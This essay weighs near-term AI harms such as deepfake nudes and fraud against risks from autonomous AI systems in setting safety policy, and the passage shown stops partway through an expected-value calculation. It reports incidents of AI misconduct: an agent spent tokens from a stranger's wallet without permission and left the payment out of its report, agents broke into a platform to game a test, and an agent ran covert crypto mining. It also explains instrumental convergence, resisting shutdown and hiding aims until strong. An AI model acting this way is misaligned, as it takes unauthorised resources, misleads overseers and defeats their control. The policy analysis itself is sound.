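# Near-term AI harms and autonomous-system risks: how safety policy sets its priorities

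## The two groups of AI risks and why people set them against each other

AI safety policy covers the laws, standards and public spending that governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from harming people. People who want AI to be safe disagree about what governments should address first. Some prioritize the harm that AI-generated deception, misinformation and harassment already cause. Others prioritize the risk from AI systems that act on their own and could gather enough money, computing power or access to escape human control. The two groups have argued for roughly a decade, partly because officials can give serious attention to only a few problems at a time.

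In August 2025, girls at a middle school in Thibodaux, Louisiana, heard that classmates were sharing AI-generated nudes of them. They asked a guidance counsellor and then a sheriff's deputy for help, but the adults found nothing because the pictures were on Snapchat, which deletes messages seconds after they are viewed. That afternoon, a 13-year-old victim saw a boy showing the images on the school bus and attacked him. The school district expelled her, and she spent more than ten weeks away from her school (Hollingsworth and Brook, 2025, *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*). Investigators eventually found fake nudes of eight pupils and two adults, and the sheriff's department charged two boys under a new state law against spreading such images.

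In the other case, in June 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get its code running on a test version of the Ethereum network. Running code there costs small fees, paid in tokens with almost no real-world value, and nobody had given the model a funded account or permission to spend. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, describes what followed. The model failed to get free tokens, so it wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases (the words that unlock an account) were public. It found one with enough tokens, reasoned in its logs about whether it had permission, decided that the spending was acceptable, and paid. It left the payment out of its final report, and OpenAI learned of it three months later, during an audit.

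Suppose a legislator has one free month to spend on one of these cases. The Louisiana case has a known victim and some fairly obvious fixes, since the district was still using a 2018 cyberbullying curriculum. The state already had a law on spreading the images, so the legislator would spend the month closing gaps. *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (Curtis, 2026) reports on two bills that followed the case. The wallet case has no real victim, but the company took three months to notice what its system had done, and its public tracker listed 19 incidents of models breaking instructions or safety rules by October 2026. Legislators have taken an interest in such incidents too. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask about similar cases. One of them,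 Pat Ryan, promised hearings if the Democrats won the House of Representatives that November, as Fortune (2026) reported in September.

### What belongs in each group

*Near-term harms* are harms that AI already causes or helps people cause. The most relevant here are deception, misinformation and harassment. The legal blog Inside Privacy lists scams, fraud, blackmail, extortion, defamation and sexual images made without consent among the criminal uses of AI-generated content. It adds that deepfakes, realistic fakes of real people, are getting harder to spot, and that pornographic ones disproportionately affect women and girls. The academic field concerned with present-day harms, usually called AI ethics, covers more than this. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, also includes biased algorithms, privacy, intellectual property and AI's carbon footprint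 among the field's subjects.

*Autonomous-system risks* are risks from AI systems that pursue goals on their own, acquire resources and may escape human control. The term is often confused with two narrower ones. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *Existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The wallet payment is an example of an autonomous-system risk, but not of either narrower term, because OpenAI could still inspect the model and tighten its restrictions, and did so.

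"On their own" also needs some care. The models that broke into Hugging Face were not pursuing a goal they had chosen, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in July. OpenAI had set them a hacking test, with safety limits deliberately reduced, and they went after the answers because that was the easiest way to get a good score. The definition requires only that the models chose their method, so it covers systems that have no goals of their own.

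People worry about an AI system that acquires even a little money because resources help with almost any goal. Häggström sets out the usual reasoning, which separates a system's final goal (what it is ultimately trying to bring about) from its instrumental goals (steps on the way). Curing a disease and making paperclips are very different final goals, but having more money and computing power would help with both, as would avoiding being switched off. A sufficiently capable system might therefore seek such things even though nobody asked it to. The wallet case fits this pattern on a tiny scale, since the task needed fees and the model found a way to pay them. A second incident fits less well. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper on an agent called ROME, describes training runs in which the agent diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer.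 No prompt had asked for either step, and neither was necessary for the assigned tasks. The paper calls such behaviours "instrumental side effects", but it is hard to say what goal the mining served.

### Deception appears on both lists

People use AI to deceive others, as when a fraudster clones a voice or a schoolboy passes off a fabricated nude as real. AI systems may also deceive the people who oversee them. The missing payment in the wallet model's report may be a small example, though an omission does not establish an intention to mislead. Häggström describes a more serious case, in which a system hides its real aims or abilities until it is too strong for discovery to matter. Evaluators would learn little from testing a system that behaves well only while it is being tested.

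The remedies have little in common. Requiring companies to label synthetic video would not stop a model from editing its account of its own work, and auditing model logs would not have found the pictures on Snapchat. A bill "against AI deception" could address either problem, so its sponsors should specify whether they mean people using AI to deceive others or models deceiving people.

The two groups of risks are still connected. Häggström notes that an AI system seeking power would not need robots if it could get people to act for it, and that this would take skill at social manipulation. A model that writes very persuasive lies for a swindler already has much of that skill. Progress in persuasion therefore adds to both concerns, even if the harm happens in different ways.

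### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

For years the common labels for the two groups were "near-term" and "long-term", but timing no longer separates them. Häggström recalls that as late as 2021, forecasts tended to put AI capable of rivalling humanity for control decades away. By 2024 they often put it less than ten years away. He thinks it confusing to call something "long-term" when many leading experts expect it within the decade, and proposes dropping the term. The incidents of 2026 strengthen his point, at least for the milder risks in the "long-term" group, since the unauthorised payment has already happened.

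The trouble runs the other way too. Discrimination by algorithm is a standard "near-term" issue, but nobody expects it to be over soon.

The labels also hide what people disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, give the example of the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who in 2016 argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Two other researchers, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think this argument about timing obscured the real dispute, which was over how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

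### Four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone take the near/long distinction apart into four:

- *Capabilities*: does the concern relate to current AI systems or to much more advanced ones?
- *Impacts*: do the effects on society come at once, or far into the future?
- *Certainty*: are the effects well understood, or speculative?
- *Extremity*: does the concern cover effects of every size, or mainly the very large ones?

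Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are each a spectrum. The first two both concern time, and people often conflate them. They then overlook questions such as "what will today's algorithms do to inequality in fifty years?", which involve current technology and distant effects. Certainty and extremity better explain why a person chooses one problem over another. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the tension between working on what is well understood and working on what might be enormous is a central cause of the divide.

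Three cases make the scheme easier to judge. Two are the fake image and the resource-acquiring agent. The third, which sits between them, is an imagined influence campaign in which a government uses several hundred AI agents to run false accounts before a foreign election. The agents write, reply and adjust their message without anyone approving each post. The placements below are rough and open to dispute.

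| | Fake image | Influence campaign run by agents | Resource-acquiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Cheap tools available today | Today's agents, though better ones would need less supervision | Today's models in the incidents; far stronger ones in the feared version |
| Impacts | The same day, with damage to schooling that can last years | The weeks before a vote, perhaps years of lost trust | Slight so far; permanent in the feared version |
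| Certainty | High for the single case | Middling: posts are easy to count, changed minds are not | High for the incidents, contested for the feared version |
| Extremity | Grave for each victim, and there are many victims | Anything from no effect to a changed election result | Anything from a few worthless tokens to extinction |

The influence campaign belongs to both groups. People direct it and use it to deceive other people, which clearly makes it a near-term harm. But it is also an autonomous-system risk, because it runs on agents that act without approval at each step. They could begin buying server time with stolen cards to keep their accounts active, which the operators might not expect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert review, sorts risks by cause instead of by date. It places influence and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.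 Sorting by cause is clearer, but a campaign that starts as malicious use could become a loss of control partway through.

The agent's column is unusual because nearly every cell needs two entries, one for what happened, which is certain and trivial, and one for what people fear, which is extreme and disputed. Whether the legislator should devote the month to the agent depends on how strongly the small event is evidence for the large one, and no sorting scheme can answer that. Computer Weekly reports that in February 2026 the expert review's view was that AI systems could not yet bring about a loss of control, and that nobody could say when or how they might. The wallet and Hugging Face incidents came later. The evidence on the fake image is stronger, though weaker than it appears, since the same review found the overall scale of malicious use hard to assess for lack of systematic data.

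### Objections to the other labels

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines problems with the labels "near-term", "long-term", "ethics" and "safety". "Near-term" can belittle people who care about present harms by implying that they are short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters those who claim it. Calling only one side "ethics" is odd because the other side's concern for future generations is also an ethical position. Reserving "safety" for human extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the person it picks out.

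Bristow and colleagues also object to the idea of two camps. Security professionals, regulators, open-source developers and people who want AI to advance faster all have views that fit neither stereotype, and people on both the political left and right worry about uncontrollable AI. They still use two capitalised labels to discuss the stereotypes, because public debate relies on them. They also accept that there is a real disagreement about whether it will eventually be possible to build agents that nobody can control. One side thinks it will, and the other considers the chance negligible in the foreseeable future.

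The term "near-term harms" therefore keeps a word that has caused problems before. The word is fine to use if it means only that the harm has begun, and implies nothing about when the harm will end or how much it matters.

### How the split arose

By 2016, people often complained that talk of future AI distracts from present problems. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out two years earlier, and celebrities had taken up its warnings. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, treats a 2016 *New York Times* article by Kate Crawford, then a Microsoft researcher, as representative of this complaint. She called the worry about superhuman machines "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and named sexism and racism built into algorithms. At a series of White House events that year, many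 speakers also urged prioritizing short-term concerns over long-term ones. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had already compared fear of advanced AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars.

Some researchers soon tried to reconcile the two groups. Baum called them "presentists" and "futurists", and argued that they should stop debating and unite around concern for AI's effects on society, against researchers who pursue AI only for its intellectual interest. A year later, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division into two camps a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections between them. Until then, the dispute was mostly among academics.

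Two open letters in the spring of 2023 changed that. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures. Bristow and colleagues recount that other researchers working on the harms of AI objected strongly because they thought the letter favoured speculative risks over damage the industry was already doing. In May the Center for AI Safety published the second letter, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In June an editorial in *Nature* was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

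Häggström expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. This finding deserves some caution because he places himself mostly on the safety side, and it concerns only calls for silence. Bristow and colleagues collected grievances from both camps. People worried about present harms report that companies punished them for speaking up, and people worried about uncontrollable AI report being mocked rather than answered with arguments.

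## The case for putting near-term harms first

People who want governments to deal with near-term harms first disagree about whether AI could ever cause human extinction. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, quote *The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, which calls the evidence for such scenarios thin, "we'd say even nonexistent". The AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues took a milder view in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (July 2023). They consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely but possible, and want some research on it to continue. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a September 2025 position paper from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but object to letting them override everything else. Supporters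 of putting near-term harms first therefore only have to show that fraud, deepfakes and similar harms should take priority in the next law or hearing, not that the extreme scenarios are impossible.

People who would put near-term harms first give four reasons. Researchers have documented these harms and can identify the victims. Officials can see whether policies to reduce them work. Dealing with them now builds rules and institutions that later risks will require anyway. And talk of extinction draws attention away from near-term harms and lets AI companies choose what gets discussed. Most of the public argument is about this last claim, but someone could reject it and still find the other three reasons convincing.

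### Known harms and identifiable victims

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", which Price and Connelly (2023) quote and dispute in *Nature and the Machines*. A month earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had contrasted risks that are "real and here now" with a science-fiction future. Richards and colleagues argue on moral grounds that the foremost concern should be preventing suffering that existing or soon-to-exist technology can certainly cause. Putting near-term harms first also has a practical advantage. A legislator can find out, almost hour by hour, what happened to the Louisiana pupils and ask whether a proposed law would have changed it, which nobody can do for an AI takeover.

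Known harms can also be very large. Meredith Whittaker, who heads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, says in *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'* (Mohan, 2026) that the fear of AI turning on humanity has no scientific basis and that the immediate danger is careless use. She cites a CNN report, which Mohan treats as an allegation, that a chatbot used by American intelligence services invented information about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear material, and that the United States prepared a military response. If the report is right, a faulty program with no goals of its own nearly started a war.

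Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for exposing bias in facial analysis software, also objects to the focus on existential risk. In her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, she writes about AI weapons, individual deaths and structural violence, the damage that unjust institutions do. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) complain in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that she moves between these without separating them. The complaint is fair, but she is probably pointing out that none of the three requires a superintelligent machine.

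Price and Connelly reply that a harm's severity matters as well as its certainty. (Both have held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they aren't neutral either.) They borrow a rule from ordinary safety practice, that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. Emergency rooms run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one patient with a dangerous heart problem is much worse than running an unnecessary test. By the same reasoning, a one per cent chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a harm does not take priority over that just because it is certain.

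Müller and Spielkamp distrust calculations that multiply a probability of extinction by the number of lives at stake. Repeated trials can establish how often a coin lands heads, but a probability of extinction is an opinion, usually obtained by polling experts about an event without precedent. Multiplying even one per cent by all future generations gives a number large enough to outweigh any present concern, including human rights, however unreliable the one per cent is. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. These objections are strong against calculations with near-infinite stakes. They are weaker against the figure of 80 million, which counts only people now alive, and not knowing a probability is a poor reason to treat it as zero.

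The incidents of 2026 have also weakened the charge that autonomous-system risks are purely hypothetical. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and one paid from a stranger's wallet. Bender and colleagues recommend Eryk Salvaggio's essay *Models Don't Go Rogue* to counter the idea that the models "escaped containment". Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, has a more general reason for doubting what companies report about their models. She told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that AI research is "corporate-driven and sloppy", with researchers neglecting basics such as documentation and keeping test questions out of the training data. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) concludes from that summer's reports that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. The incidents support regulating how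 companies test agents, but they are much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction.

### Policies that officials can test

A law against sexual deepfakes can fail in ways that people notice, such as victims continuing to complain or prosecutors bringing no cases, and the legislature can then amend it. Researchers can also check companies' safeguards. AlgorithmWatch examined how language models handled misinformation around regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that the safeguards did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. A company can fix a defect that specific, and researchers can check again at the next election.

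Unlike policies on near-term harms, policies against superintelligent AI provide no feedback on whether they work. If a government adopted a policy to prevent extinction and extinction did not follow, nobody could tell whether the policy had helped. Richards and colleagues argue that the unknowns multiply as forecasts reach further ahead, until planning around them becomes impractical. They write that guessing how a superintelligence might manipulate people is intellectually interesting but gives a regulator nothing to do, whereas governments can already train people to resist AI-assisted scams.

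Price and Connelly instead see the lack of feedback as a reason for more caution, because nobody can learn by trial and error about a new risk whose first clear result might be the disaster. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. Two dozen successful flights had not shown whether the risk of catastrophic failure was closer to the one in 100,000 launches that NASA's managers aimed for or the roughly one in 100 estimated by engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed.

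Near-term harms and autonomous-system risks also differ less in testability than they did in 2023. Officials cannot test a defence against extinction, but they can test how quickly a company notices an unauthorised payment like the one in the wallet case. Near-term policies can be tested only if somebody collects the figures, which are often missing for malicious use of AI. The argument from testing therefore favours working on problems whose failures are visible, and these now include some autonomous-system risks.

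### Institutions that later risks will need

Müller and Spielkamp want today's decisions to "leave behind institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives". They describe a chain of events in which human rights violations erode democracy, and the weakened democracies fail to coordinate and so cannot deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as an AI with the wrong goals. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions, give it much less attention, perhaps because it is harder to model. Müller and Spielkamp admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

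Some of the institutions already exist. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses AI executives of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them liable under current law. Courts that make companies pay for their chatbots' false statements today will have some relevant experience when a company's agent empties a bank account. Privacy rules might also carry over. Whittaker warned in June 2026 that AI agents such as Microsoft's Copilot amount to a backdoor into private data (Constantin, 2026, *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*). Restricting what an agent can access would protect its user's messages now and limit what a misbehaving agent could take.

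People who fear extinction often accept much of this. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME article, Brauner and Chan argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The disagreement is over whether that would be enough. Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim that it would be, which they call the "argument from human frailty". According to this argument, AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, poor foresight and weak regulation. We have good reasons to correct those failings anyway, so there is little need to devote many resources to scenarios of AI takeover.

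Swoboda and colleagues find that the argument's last step does not follow. Regulators may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which human failings matter most. If a defender counts every conceivable AI disaster as a human failing, the advice to reduce human failings gives no guidance.

Institutions built for near-term harms also differ in how useful they would be against autonomous-system risks. Incident reporting and independent audits would plausibly help, while a service for removing fake nudes would not. Liability applies only after the damage is done, so it can address theft but would be useless after human extinction. Richards and colleagues would answer that before AI could cause such a disaster, people would have to automate mining, shipping, chip-making and power supply, and could stop at each step. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that these chances to stop would be enough against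 a superintelligence that could use hacking, trade and persuasion to get around them. They have more hope of stopping before anyone builds one, but note that no laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

### The charge of distraction

According to Swoboda and colleagues, *Nature*'s editors complained that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which benefits technology companies and weakens calls for regulation. They also complained that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk. Critics in 2026 make similar complaints, with more emphasis on money. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru told Duran (2026) that she asked Elon Musk in 2015 why he did not regard climate change as the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every single human, and AI could.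 She hears in such warnings a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they do not. She connects the latest warnings to the share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing, and to the defence contracts they want.

A month earlier, executives of the leading AI companies had just joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Gebru called what was happening "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In her view, executives who advertise their products as superintelligent avoid a conversation about "faulty, unreliable systems".

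Bender and Hanna describe people who fear AI and people who promote it as "two sides of the same coin", because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient subject for a company, because profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Either way, the worry costs the company nothing this year. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writes that people overlook data centres and military AI in the meantime.

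Some people make the complaint without suspecting a marketing plan. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus thinks constant talk of that kind has made AI's real harms worse. He also defends Coxon against personal smears and accepts that some of what Coxon says is true.

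Gebru's account of the motive is hard to test because she treats the warnings first as a build-up to the share sales and then as an excuse for not going through with them. It is unclear what a company could do that would count against her account. Price and Connelly offer a useful rule, which is to filter out attacks on a messenger's motives unless they bear on whether the message is credible. Motives do affect credibility when a company is the only source for what its model did, but much less when the warning comes from an academic with nothing to sell. Establishing what companies actually want requires evidence about their money and lobbying.

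### The distraction argument in steps

The distraction hypothesis mostly circulates in interviews and opinion pieces, although a paper by academic ethicists makes the case too, as the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes. Swoboda and colleagues turned the popular versions into a formal argument. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and a reader should weigh their verdict with that in mind. (One of Richards's three co-authors, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google.) The argument runs as follows:

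1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders direct their legislative proposals at possible future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
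3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take effort away from addressing present harms.

Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But the editors' critics find no evidence that fear of extinction was the cause. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors, and the faster development that followed alarmed people. More money could also pay for work on both groups of risks. This is their most convincing reply, although we can't tell from a funding total whether governments are racing each other, the editors' other worry.

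Swoboda and colleagues respond to the concern about executives' dominance by pointing out that academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues concede that executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from current harms, but they blame ordinary commercial interest for this and argue that existential risk strengthens the case for regulating now. The concession matters because Gebru objects to this lobbying, and the White House signing looks rather like what she describes. It is still unproven that warnings about extinction helped bring about that signing.

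Swoboda and colleagues are weaker on how companies frame AI risk. They give two examples of companies doing something other than pointing to the distant future. Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, and whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. But a company can silence its staff about its own failures and still talk about the distant future. They argue more convincingly that frightening people is a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters tend to want more of it.

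The evidence about politicians is clearer but old. It shows that they were not ignoring near-term harms, at least in California and the White House. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs.

Swoboda and colleagues answer the linking premise by arguing that attention is not always zero-sum, and that thinking about a very large risk can lead people to consider the many smaller problems that might contribute to it. They rely on a December 2023 blog post by Erich Grunewald, who found that search interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, had held steady or grown. They allow for some distraction. For example, a person worried about bias might want to pay for cleaning up training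 data, which would achieve nothing on some views of existential risk. Overall, they judge the claims "largely unsupported".

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Swoboda and colleagues' verdict is fair to the argument as they reconstruct it. Critics often assert that extinction talk causes the things they dislike, but seldom show it. However, the reconstruction requires all four effects together, when a critic may need only one. Swoboda and colleagues also hold the two sides to different standards of evidence. They reject the link between extinction talk and investment because ChatGPT could have caused both, yet ChatGPT could equally have caused the growing interest in AI ethics. Interest in near-term harms may have grown and still be smaller than it would have been without the doomsday headlines. Ruling that out would require a controlled comparison, for instance experiments that show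 people warnings about one risk and measure their concern about the other.

The reconstruction also leaves out the design of rules. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing AI models and training data openly. These limits make sense to someone who fears an AI system spreading beyond human control, but they could hinder efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies. Such a rule could make present harms harder to deal with even if nobody has forgotten about them. The reconstruction also misses Müller and Spielkamp's complaint about ranking. Swoboda and colleagues correctly observe that many people who worry about existential risk care about present harms too, but Müller and Spielkamp object to a method of calculation that gives the larger risk priority every time the two compete.

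Price and Connelly call it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. That is a reasonable answer for the public or a newspaper, but less reasonable for a legislature, because officials' time is limited. "Governments only pass a certain number of laws each year", as Richards and colleagues put it, and calling something a global priority means ranking it above other things. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the extinction statement, adds that a priority must be urgent as well as important. It argues that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments.

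Limited time does not prove the distraction hypothesis either. The legislator with one free month must choose between the fake images and the agents, so one bill does crowd out the other. Across a whole legislature, though, a hearing on runaway agents might displace a hearing on deepfakes or one on farm subsidies. Richards and colleagues think that making extinction a priority would draw attention from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as from AI's present harms, but they do not show how much of the loss would fall on those present harms.

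## The case for putting autonomous-system risks first

People who want governments to deal with autonomous-system risks first usually start from the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023. Its single sentence places the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. According to its preamble, the statement was kept short because experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a single sentence would let them see how many others shared that concern.

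The sentence does not rank extinction above fraud or deepfakes, and it does not mention autonomy. Someone who fears only that terrorists will use AI to make a weapon could have signed it. Supporters of putting autonomous-system risks first therefore also need to explain how AI systems might escape control, and why a legislator with one free month should spend it on that risk.

### From an ordinary goal to a catastrophe

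Hinton gave a short version of the first argument in September 2026, the month he spoke at a briefing for American senators. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems' main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them" and that, even if nobody has bad intentions, a system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much longer version. Its writers included MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares.

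The argument begins with the difficulty of giving an AI system the goal its developers intend. They must choose a goal that is safe for a very capable system to pursue, and then get the system to adopt it. Both steps already go wrong in simple systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects examples, although he rejects the larger argument. One agent, rewarded for minimising the number of visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but came to pursue the keys themselves and ignored the chests wherever keys were plentiful. MIRI compares training with natural selection, which favoured people who ate well and produced people who like sugar and fat, tastes that served them well only until junk food was invented.

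The next step, which Häggström described, is that survival and resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because the altered agent would no longer pursue the present one. Even an agent with a modest goal might not behave modestly. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep acquiring resources to check the count, and then to confirm that its checks were correct, as long as it did not have to give up anything it cared about.

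A sufficiently capable system might act on these reasons. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which captures pieces because that helps it win, not out of hostility. If an opponent blocks one plan, Stockfish finds another. Companies want general AI systems with the same persistence, since a customer with a six-month project needs a system that keeps going when plans fail. Such a system would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. It might also behave well until it was strong enough to resist.

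By then people might be unable to correct the mistake, because a system that had taken control would stop them from trying again. MIRI expects such a system to use land, energy and even the atmosphere for other purposes, and perhaps to remove people because they could build a rival. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively.

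Most people could accept the argument without being that certain, and many of its supporters aren't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described disaster as plausible but not inevitable in a January 2026 essay, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven. The thesis depends on how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a system with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system.

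### Scale, irreversibility and time to prepare

If the argument is even partly right, its supporters have at least two reasons for putting autonomous-system risks first. The most obvious is scale, since the worst outcome would kill everyone. Another is irreversibility. A society that handles fraud badly for ten years can still do better afterward and compensate some of the victims. Extinction would make any such correction impossible, and a permanent loss of control might do so even if everyone survived.

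The remaining reason is that safeguards take time to prepare. A deepfake law that comes two years late leaves two years of victims unprotected but works from then on, whereas a safeguard against loss of control is useless if it comes after control is gone. Governments therefore have to begin well before the danger is plain, and they are slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Hinton thinks there may be only a year or two left to prepare, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave that October. Public opinion takes time as well. Bengio told New Humanist, in *He who fights monsters and AI*, that public awareness is "one of the most important factors" in managing catastrophic AI risk.

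*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes the most developed case for urgency. Amodei's first reason for slowing down is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control these systems. His second reason is the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He thinks a group of agents with equally bad goals and greater abilities could, within six to twelve months, take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

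The botnet would be a disaster, but people would survive it, so Amodei's case for urgency works even for readers who find extinction far-fetched. But it loses some of the force of the arguments from scale and irreversibility, because an internet takeover would be a very large harm of a fairly ordinary kind, and policymakers would have to weigh it against other very large harms.

Amodei is also not a neutral forecaster. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. When Amodei asked in June for mandatory testing for loss of control and other dangers, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that people would accuse him of locking in his company's dominance. Karpf mainly objects to letting the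 industry police itself. That is a good reason to have someone else set the pace, but a weaker reason to have no one set it.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Comparing policies requires knowing the size of each harm, its probability, and the share of it that each policy would remove.

A legislature has time for one AI law. Over the next ten years, AI-assisted fraud and harassment will hurt 20 million people, and each will lose the equivalent of 0.05 years (about 18 days) of healthy life, for a total of one million healthy years. A fraud law that prevents a fifth of this loss saves 200,000 healthy years.

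The alternative is an agent law, which would make companies report incidents and let officials shut systems down. The catastrophe it is meant to prevent would kill eight billion people who would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average, a loss of 320 billion healthy years. Suppose that the chance of this within ten years is 1 in 100, and that the law removes a hundredth of that risk. The expected saving is:

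320 billion × 1/100 × 1/100 = 32 million healthy years

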